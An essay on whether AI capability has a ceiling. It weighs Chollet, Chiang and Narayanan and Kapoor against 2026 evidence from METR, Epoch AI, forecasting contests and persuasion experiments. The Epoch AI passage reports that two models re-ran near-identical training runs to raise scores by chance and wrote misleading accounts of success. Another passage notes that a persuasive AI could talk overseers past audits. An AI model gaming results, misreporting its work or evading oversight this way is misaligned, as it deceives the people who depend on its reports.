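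In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky disputes the idea that only civilisations make great advances. He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything human players had learned. He also mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. He infers that many brains combine their intelligence poorly when they can communicate only through slow human language.

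These examples are less convincing for science than for games. A Go program can play millions of games in a perfect simulation, and the rules determine who won. A biologist who studies ageing has no such simulation and must wait for experiments. Chollet is right that a mind's surroundings hold it back in such cases, but the limit on how quickly it learns is clearer than any limit on how capable it can become.

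Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same speed. He guessed that bottlenecks would waste most of this advantage, but that AI might still progress 50 times faster. He also rejected Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress only linearly or level off, pointing out that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially as people found ways around shortages.

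He broadly agreed, however, that science has recently advanced at a steady pace, which he blamed on human bureaucracies. He did not expect bureaucracy to slow down a single unified mind. But if the cause is that the easy discoveries are running out, a machine would face the same problem, so the exchange leaves the speed of self-improvement open.

### Chiang's comparison with IQ

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (31 March 2021), Chiang observes that many people have an IQ of 130 and some have an IQ of 160, but none of them has found a way to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a genius. Nobody can do anything comparable for animals either. He therefore sees no reason to assume that a person with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise the IQ of someone like themselves to 350.

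Chiang applies a similar test to speed. He imagines that engineers take a program as capable as an average programmer and run it a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task, and doubts that the result would be a more intelligent program.

*Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* responds that Chiang's steps are too large. Fifty gains of one IQ point would also lead from 300 to 350. But this works only if each step is about as easy as the last, which is the point in dispute. Its better objection is that engineers can give a program more computing power, whereas nobody can attach a second brain to their own. This can work even if the engineers don't fully understand the resulting network. Developers have made language models far more capable since 2020 without learning how to raise anyone's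 IQ, so the failure to raise human IQ is little evidence that programs can't be made more capable.

The room example is a more serious challenge, because speed alone may not give a thinker an insight they would never otherwise have had. But a program needn't work alone. Thousands of copies could try different approaches, test them on real systems and share the results, much as a research community does.

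Chiang also suggests that there may be a limit to how general an intelligence can be. This is the closest he comes to the ceiling claim, but such a limit could be far above the human level. His main conclusion, which resembles Chollet's, is that recursive self-improvement takes place in civilisation as a whole, not in individuals. The response *Until Its Time Comes* broadly agrees with him on this.

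### Slow growth without a ceiling

A simple equation separates the speed of self-improvement from its limit. Let I be an AI's ability at AI research, and suppose that it grows at a rate that depends on its current level:

dI/dt = c · I^k

Here c covers other influences on progress, such as computing power, and k describes how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If k = 1, doubling ability doubles the rate of progress. If k is between 0 and 1, doubling ability raises the rate by less than that, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder. For a starting level I₀ and any k other than 1, the solution is

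I(t) = [I₀^(1−k) + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1−k))

The table gives the results for c = 1 and a starting level of 1.

| k | Formula | Ability at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | √(1 + 2t) | about 4.6 |
| 0 | 1 + t | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | none: ability becomes infinite at t = 1 |

When k is above 1, ability would become infinite in finite time. No physical system can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then. When k is 1, growth is exponential. Chollet's steady progress corresponds to k = 0.

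None of the slower cases has a ceiling. With k = 0.5, ability reaches 1,000 at about t = 61. With k = −1, where every gain makes the next one slower, it reaches 1,000 at about t = 500,000, or about 42,000 years if one unit of time is a month.

To produce a ceiling, someone has to add an assumption, for instance that progress stops as ability approaches a maximum M:

dI/dt = c · I^k · (1 − I/M)

The ceiling claim is true only if M is close to the level of the best humans. Evidence that progress is slow, or that it takes more and more effort, does not show how high M is.

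Ability could also level off if c shrinks quickly. For example, if k = 0.5 and c falls as e^(−t), ability never passes 2.25. But this limit comes from dwindling resources, and a developer who kept investing could pass it.

### Evidence from late 2026

When Chollet and Chiang wrote their essays, AI did little of the work of AI research. By 2026 it did enough for outsiders to try to measure its effect on the research. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of this effect at the AI company Anthropic.

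METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Their main measure was an index combining many benchmark results. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

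The estimate depends considerably on the method. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this difference arose because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Readers can't check all of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

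Even so, the finding counts against a forecast of steady progress. On METR's main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Chollet was writing about civilisation as a whole, so one company's results over a year don't refute him, and they don't determine k. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The evidence so far shows one acceleration and doesn't settle whether it will compound.

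A test by the research group Epoch AI in October found that AI still did poorly at a whole research project. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced this method.

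On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. This fell to 15 per cent after Epoch AI excluded illegitimate improvements and adjusted for Sol's technique making training much slower. Sol also seems to have borrowed from methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also failed to match the paper's results, although the paper was probably in their training data.

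This was a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have done. Their result is compatible with METR's, because AI can speed up a team by writing code and running experiments while people decide what is worth trying and check the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify from research in general.

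Epoch AI's result somewhat supports Newport's dismissal of recursive self-improvement, but it is evidence about current AI, not the best AI anyone could build.

### Chollet's later views

Chollet has continued to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. In an interview excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but expects a new bottleneck to appear whenever one part of a system improves.

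In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills. He also designed a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test it. In a 2025 comment reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, Chollet said that a machine that fails the puzzles has almost no ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, but that passing them shows only that it has some.

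A later version, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into an unfamiliar game, where it must work out what to do. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*. In July 2026 OpenAI changed the test setup so that Sol kept its earlier reasoning and compressed its history instead of losing the oldest part. In OpenAI's comparison, this raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, so some of the apparent gap between the model and people came from the test setup. The ARC tests use tasks that people do easily and machines do badly, so they don't measure how far machines could surpass people.

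Chollet's criticism of current models is closest to the no-method claim. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) says that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, has "plateaued on true generalization". According to Mindscape's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, he thinks language models will never be truly intelligent but other kinds of AI might be. He has since founded a laboratory, Ndea, to develop another kind. The Decoder reports that Ndea's planned system would collect reusable ideas as it solved problems and improve itself through experience. Summify's summary of an interview adds that Chollet wants to remove people from the cycle of improvement.

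Chollet comes closer to saying that AI cannot be much more capable than humans in a post on X, where he objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that can grow without limit, like height. He argues that if intelligence is the efficiency of learning, it must have an upper limit. He compares approaching that limit to making a ball rounder, where further improvements soon hardly matter. He grants that smart people are not quite at the limit and that machines will have other advantages, such as greater speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

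This claim by a prominent AI researcher goes further than his 2017 essay. It still depends on people being close to the optimum, and the post offers no measurement of how close they are. Tools are also a poor substitute for some of the advantages he lists. For example, a physicist can extend their memory with a notebook, but no tool lets them do a year's thinking in an afternoon.

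## Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: people are already near the limit

Chollet thinks people are close to being the best possible learners, but he doesn't say how close, or on which tasks. Two Princeton University computer scientists, professor Arvind Narayanan and doctoral candidate Sayash Kapoor, are more specific. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the clearest statement of such a limit by working computer scientists. It names two tasks on which they think trained people already do about as well as anything could.

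The argument about human limits takes up two short parts of a 15,000-word essay. It supports the conclusion that people can keep control of advanced AI without first solving the problem of giving it human values. Most of the rest of the essay concerns how slowly organisations adopt new technology, which leads Narayanan and Kapoor to expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

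### Power and tools

Like Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is poorly defined and has no single scale, especially for comparing species. They think AI's effects depend on power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have far more power because of better knowledge and tools. They conclude that biology is not what constrains human ability. AI is another tool, so as it improves, the people who use it become more capable too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

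The history supports the claim that tools matter a great deal, but it can't show how much a better brain would matter, because all humans have nearly the same kind of brain, as Yudkowsky pointed out in his reply to Chollet.

The claim about people who have AI's help is nearly true by definition. If a machine answers 95 questions out of 100 correctly, a person who copies its answers also gets 95. This would be so however capable the machine became, so it isn't evidence of a limit. The person could also do worse by overruling the machine when it was right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. A test for a limit has to compare AI with people who have much simpler tools, as they do in their predictions.

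They also accept that AI's capabilities will probably "increase indefinitely". In their account, people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a sufficiently capable system from acquiring dangerous power, so they try to make sure that it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from acquiring that power, through measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what it can access.

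### Two predictions and an exception

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people have some important limitations, notably slowness, which they think is why machines are so far ahead in chess. But they consider speed irrelevant in most areas, because few jobs need fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. When a job does need them, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the rest.

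They therefore expect AI to "blow past human performance" on relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. On many others, they think, chance makes some error unavoidable for anyone, and human performance is "essentially near that limit". They make two concrete predictions:

- AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams, and especially if they have simple automated tools.
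- The same is true of "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

They add that making the predictions precise takes some care, since it isn't clear how much to allow for what they call minor human limitations. Their examples are poor calibration in forecasting, where someone's stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen, and limited patience in persuasion.

The predictions have no date and no threshold for "meaningfully". Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, made the first one testable by asking whether AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. The answer would be yes if AI beat expert forecasters who worked without AI, or if it beat well-regarded platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket on a representative set of questions. In December 2025 they put the probability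 of a yes at 60 per cent. The second test is closer to the original prediction, because such platforms combine the judgements of many people.

### How irreducible error works

Forecasters usually measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

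If an event has probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The second term on the right is the forecaster's error, which is zero when f equals p. The first term is the irreducible error, which remains however good the forecaster is. For an event with probability 0.7, the best expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and someone who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. On events like this one, the best possible forecaster would score only slightly better than a competent amateur, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

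Their emphasis on teams also makes sense. If one person forecasts 0.6 and another forecasts 0.8, each has an expected score of 0.22, but their average forecast of 0.7 reaches the floor of 0.21.

A small difference in score can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens. Someone who knows the true probability is 0.7 expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, a return of about 17 per cent, although their Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's. So whether one forecaster "meaningfully" outperforms another depends on what the forecasts are for.

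Poor calibration can also be a significant limitation. Someone who says 0.9 when the true probability is 0.7 can expect to score 0.25, the same as someone who answers 0.5 to everything.

The floor also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose better evidence, such as detailed local polling, lets the forecaster split cases like this evenly into two groups, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5. The event still happens 70 per cent of the time overall, but the best expected scores in the two groups are 0.09 and 0.25, so the floor falls to their average, 0.17.

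| What the forecaster knows | Probability | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the type of event | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Which group the event belongs to | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.17 |
| The outcome itself | 1 or 0 | 0 |

Better evidence lowers the floor by the variance of the revised probabilities, which is 0.04 here. That reduction is four times what the amateur would gain by correcting the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7.

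To establish that people are near the limit, Narayanan and Kapoor would need to show both that trained people make almost the best possible use of the evidence they have and that a machine couldn't get much more out of all the evidence that exists. The presence of chance doesn't show either. Speed also matters more here than they allow, even though forecasting an election doesn't require fast reactions. A team of people can't read every local newspaper, court filing and company report in a country before polling day. A machine that could read them all might be able to tell many of the 0.9 cases from the 0.5 cases.

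Their claim could still be right about some questions. If the result depends on a decision that a head of state hasn't yet made, even a machine that had read everything might do little better than a good human team. We would need to measure how many geopolitical questions are like this, and the essay doesn't do so.

### Why persuasion is a different case

The idea of irreducible error fits persuasion less well. A forecaster normally can't affect the event, but a persuader changes the outcome by choosing what to say, when and to whom. The equivalent of irreducible error would be the share of people whom nothing could persuade to do a certain thing. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate this share, or how close the best human persuaders come to persuading everyone else.

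Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticise the evidence that AI is already dangerously persuasive. One study they discuss, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, asked some participants only whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. Others risked only a small loss, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably object that this reveals little about whether a model could talk someone into a seriously harmful act, and they note that the researchers acknowledged the problem. But because the stakes in these tests were so low, the results can't rule out superhuman persuasion either.

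The allowance for patience raises another problem. Suppose a machine talks to a lonely person every day for a year and then gets their savings, when any human fraudster would have given up after a month. The victim loses the money whether we call this better persuasion or only more patience. If Narayanan and Kapoor set such cases aside, their prediction is more likely to be right but less relevant to how dangerous a persuasive machine would be.

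### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within about ten years. It responded to the essay later in 2025 in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which answers the objection about scales with the parody on supersized machines. On irreducible error, the group agrees that some areas have a level of error that nobody can get below, but sees no reason why that level should be the human one.

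For one thing, it argues that there is no single human level. The best person in a city of a million is usually better than the best in a village of 100, and the best in the world is better still. People have often called a genius the limit of human potential, and then a greater one has appeared. Better tools and methods also raise performance, even when talent stays the same.

The group applies this to forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying the accuracy of forecasts around 1985 and eventually identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them. Around 2015, the forecasting platform Metaculus developed better ways to weight and combine many people's predictions. The group suggests that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, and someone looking in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters.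 Narayanan and Kapoor chose teams with simple tools, the best available when they wrote.

The group makes a similar point about persuasion. It doubts that anyone who knew only their own village would have predicted a speaker as charismatic as Ronald Reagan. It adds that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting.

These arguments are good reasons not to assume that people are at the limit, but they don't show that much room is left. Records can keep falling as they approach a limit, if each gain is about half the last. One reader of the reply made this point about athletes, whose records now improve by smaller and smaller margins. The AI Futures Project lists advances in forecasting but doesn't measure how large each one was, so its list doesn't show whether the gains are shrinking or how much room remains.

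Some of the advances also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. With superforecasters and weighted averages, people improved through selection, training and tools, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep up with AI. The argument from evolution is also incomplete. Evolution had no reason to produce perfect forecasters, but if most of the remaining error is due to chance, even an imperfect forecaster could get close to the lowest possible error.

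The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It calls forecasting a well-chosen example, more plausibly near a theoretical maximum than energy generation is, and suspects there is only a little room for improvement. In a footnote it grants that the limits on forecasting could be "exactly where we are now", and says only that Narayanan and Kapoor have given little evidence either way. Because there are so many cognitive skills, it expects most of them to have a maximum above the current human level. This is a reasonable guess, but the Project makes it without knowing where the limits are.

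Its fallback argument is that even if AI only matched the most brilliant humans, it could still run much faster and in many copies. Irreducible error in predicting elections would not prevent this.

### What they said in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a good deal in 2026 that doesn't depend on a limit to AI's abilities. In May the journalist Derek Thompson discussed their essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He agreed that AI will affect jobs slowly but thought that its risks might justify extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, which has the same name as their essay. They explained that their view of jobs is based on how slowly new technology spreads, and that their view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society can prepare. Both arguments could be right even if AI became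 far more capable than any person.

Narayanan discussed this limit again in July, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In the edited transcript, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says chaos makes it essentially impossible for a superintelligence to predict the weather precisely a year ahead. He says that a surprising number of tasks are similar, and that "we are pretty much already at those limits".

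Weather forecasting, for example, has a limit that intelligence can't remove. Weather is chaotic, so small errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially. Suppose they double every two days. Halving them then extends a useful forecast by two days, and making them a thousand times smaller extends it by about 20 days. To extend it by a year, meteorologists would have to make them about 10⁵⁵ times smaller.

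But the weather example doesn't show that people are near the limit. Meteorologists need satellites and supercomputers to get as close as they do, and a team working by hand would be far from the limit. A machine that couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead could also still forecast it several days further ahead than anyone can now. Ren and Khoja give a 70 per cent probability that by 2050 AI systems will be able to build weather models that work 30 days ahead. They may be wrong, but the impossibility of a one-year forecast isn't evidence that they are.

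Narayanan has a second argument for tasks on which people are not yet at the limit. On the vast majority of tasks, he says, people are limited by their learning and tools rather than their biology, so better AI makes people more capable too. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act alone, and thinks people can make sure they win, a result he calls "co-superintelligence". He adds that winning might become impossible in some distant future, and that his whole framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement makes the future very different from the past.

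This second argument does not put a ceiling on AI's abilities, because if people could lose the race, AI acting alone could become more capable than people who use AI. Narayanan seems to treat this as possible, since he wants companies and governments to prevent it, partly by refusing to let AI run and own businesses.

Later in 2026 Narayanan commented on an Anthropic chart that showed how much of the company's work AI had taken over. He denied that it meant an intelligence explosion or superintelligence was close. He argued that automating tasks doesn't automate the whole process they belong to, because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He also pointed out that software companies where AI now writes almost all the code still need engineers. These are reasons to expect slower progress. He warned that a fully closed loop, in which AI improved itself without people, could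 upset the balance of control between people and machines. He considered such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself.

Narayanan has therefore kept the idea that people are already near the limit on many tasks, but made it less specific. In 2025 he and Kapoor named two tasks and made testable predictions. In the keynote he spoke of a surprising number of tasks, and his example was one on which no serious person expects success. Neither author seems to have withdrawn the original predictions. In *at a glance*, their guide to their essays, they list both the 2025 essay and the keynote as foundational and say they are expanding the essay into their next book.

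### A limit on certain tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim of a ceiling applies to certain tasks, not to AI in general. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, expect its capabilities to keep rising, and explicitly don't claim that progress will stop at the stage they describe. When they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", they are criticizing the concept, not claiming a limit on performance. The AI Futures Project therefore overstates their view when it suggests they claim that true superintelligence is impossible. The essay is easy to misread this way, though, because they also predict that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, and a reader can miss the words "who use AI".

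A limit on some tasks also needn't prevent superintelligence. A physicist can't predict a fair coin toss any better than a toddler can, but is still far more capable. If elections were similarly unpredictable, forecasting them would be a poor test of capability. A machine could still be far ahead of humans in work where chance matters less, such as mathematics, where chance doesn't impose a minimum error rate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such tasks are relatively few in the real world, but they don't count them, and even a few could matter if they included scientific research or the design of new technology.

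Their narrower claim is still evidence of what researchers believe. Both are AI researchers who stated the claim in their own names, and Narayanan repeated it 15 months later in a keynote to machine-learning researchers. The claim may also have reached policymakers. Narayanan says he has spent much of his career advising them, and according to the conference's page about the keynote, more than 75,000 people, including policymakers, read the newsletter.

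The prediction about forecasting is easier to check than the one about persuasion, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that AI has already overtaken the best human forecasters. The persuasion prediction matters more to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety. They write that advanced AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded, since an AI that could talk its overseers into anything could get past most of the audits and access limits they recommend.

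## Whether AI has passed trained people in forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Two organisations now run regular contests between AI systems and top forecasters, and several large experiments have measured how well AI persuades. The prediction does not cover mathematics, because chance does not limit accuracy there, but in mathematics AI can be compared with experts who have worked on the same problems for decades.

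### How ForecastBench scores people and machines

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public test with questions about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI points out that the answers therefore can't be in any model's training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The rest are "market" questions, which come from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket and often concern one-off events. Developers may give their systems search tools or combine several models. Cassi AI's system, for example, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning.

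There is much less data on the human side. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered later sets. The Institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked through the scoring code under a pseudonym. On a market question, the adjusted score is the forecaster's squared error minus the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due:

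adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, the superforecasters' average error was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, and a negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. The adjustment compares each group with the market on the questions that group answered, so groups can be ranked even if they answered none of the same questions.

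ForecastBench then converts the scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster would get 100 on unadjusted errors and someone who always answers 50 per cent would get 50. Dominus gives these figures for market questions on 11 August 2026:

| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% interval | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 75.6 |
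| Someone who copies the price they were shown | 0.0076 | not given | 70.9 |

Cassi leads by 0.0047. By the Brier score formula in the previous section, stating a probability about seven percentage points away from the true one worsens the expected score by that much. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so the lead may be luck.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports no statistically significant difference, across all questions, between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = 0.41) or entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, with an index of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, a company whose own model scored 67.7. AI does best on dataset questions, which reward looking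 up a lot of data. On an early ranking that uses only those questions, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* argues that ForecastBench compares a single human sample from 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that developers enter so many systems that one would eventually pass the human score by chance. The Institute concedes the first point. It says the statistical method it uses to link the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

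Another worry is that AI systems copy the market. Forecasters see each market's price from ten days before the deadline, and Dominus reports that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The Institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than the score from simply copying the price. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of their written explanations mention them. The superforecasters and Cassi therefore both get most of their score from the market price, and each adds about five points on the index.

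### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human sample by giving bots and professional forecasters the same questions at the same time. In each season of its FutureEval series, developers enter bots, and ten professionals, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer some of the bots' questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer and combines their forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. It combines the Pros' forecasts the same way. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March.

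The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. A bot score of −20 on yes-or-no questions means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22 per cent more probability than the bots did, since e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the bot team's scores for every season in which it faced the Pros:

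| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For spring 2026, Metaculus calculated a 95 per cent interval of −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.1. Either the Pros or the bots could therefore be ahead by several points, but the results are very close to a draw. Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did.

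AI has no meaningful lead in either contest. Despite the title of its July essay, Astral Codex Ten judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart, and guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. Ren and Khoja's deadline for AI to meaningfully outperform most trained humans passed at the end of November, and the contest scores don't clearly meet either of their tests. Their prediction also concerned geopolitical events, whereas many of the contest questions are about business, technology or sport.

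### Whether forecasting has a limit near the human level

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a draw if people and AI had both reached the limit. But there would also be a draw for a while if AI was improving quickly and happened to be passing people in 2026. The bots went from a heavy defeat to near equality in about a year, so the contests don't yet show which explanation is right. Astral Codex Ten proposes waiting to see whether AI levels off at about the standard of the best people, in which case there may be something special about that standard. If AI goes far beyond it, people should expect the same in other skills. The essay predicts that the answer will be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

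The spring results already contain a hint that neither team had reached the limit on every question. The width of the interval implies that the two teams' scores on a single question typically differed by about 18 points, which is the difference between giving the actual outcome a 60 per cent chance and giving it 50 per cent. At most one of those forecasts can be the best possible one on the available evidence. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts that differ by d lowers the expected Brier score by (d/2)². For a difference of ten percentage points, that is 0.0025, so combining the teams' forecasts would bring a small gain. This estimate excludes any gain from evidence that both teams missed.

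AI's advantage in finding such evidence is already large. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take a skilled forecaster a week. For one question, an AI forecaster read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with Preseen, which built this forecaster, so he isn't neutral, but he also reports that it can't open some web pages and is sometimes overconfident or misapplies probability. Developers can probably fix the web page problem quite easily, which suggests that today's systems haven't reached their limit.

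Speed also lets AI earn more from the same accuracy. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast that took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost $8. The founder of one forecasting company said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. His story is weak evidence of accuracy, and luck may have played a part. But an AI that is only as accurate as a good human can bet on hundreds of markets a week, which is more than a human can manage.

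Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, believes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions. But experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that AI still did worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, that year. In November an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). The forecasters' error looks at least partly avoidable, since they could have done better by taking the trend in AI's mathematical ability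 more seriously.

It is still possible that AI can't become much better than the best human teams at ordinary forecasting questions. The only evidence for this is that AI has reached their level and hasn't yet clearly passed it.

### Persuasion

Four experiments published in 2025 tested AI in live conversations. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The partner was either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for succeeding. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people had short debates with a person or a model, and in some debates the opponent was given personal details about them, such as age and political leaning.

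The other two studies were about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), models argued for a candidate before real elections.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1,242 in the United States | People paid to persuade | Quiz takers followed the AI 68% of the time and people 60% |
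| Salvi and colleagues | 900 in the United States | Human debaters | With personal details, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of debates that weren't tied |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About 77,000 in Britain | No persuasion, or a written message | Up to about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement |
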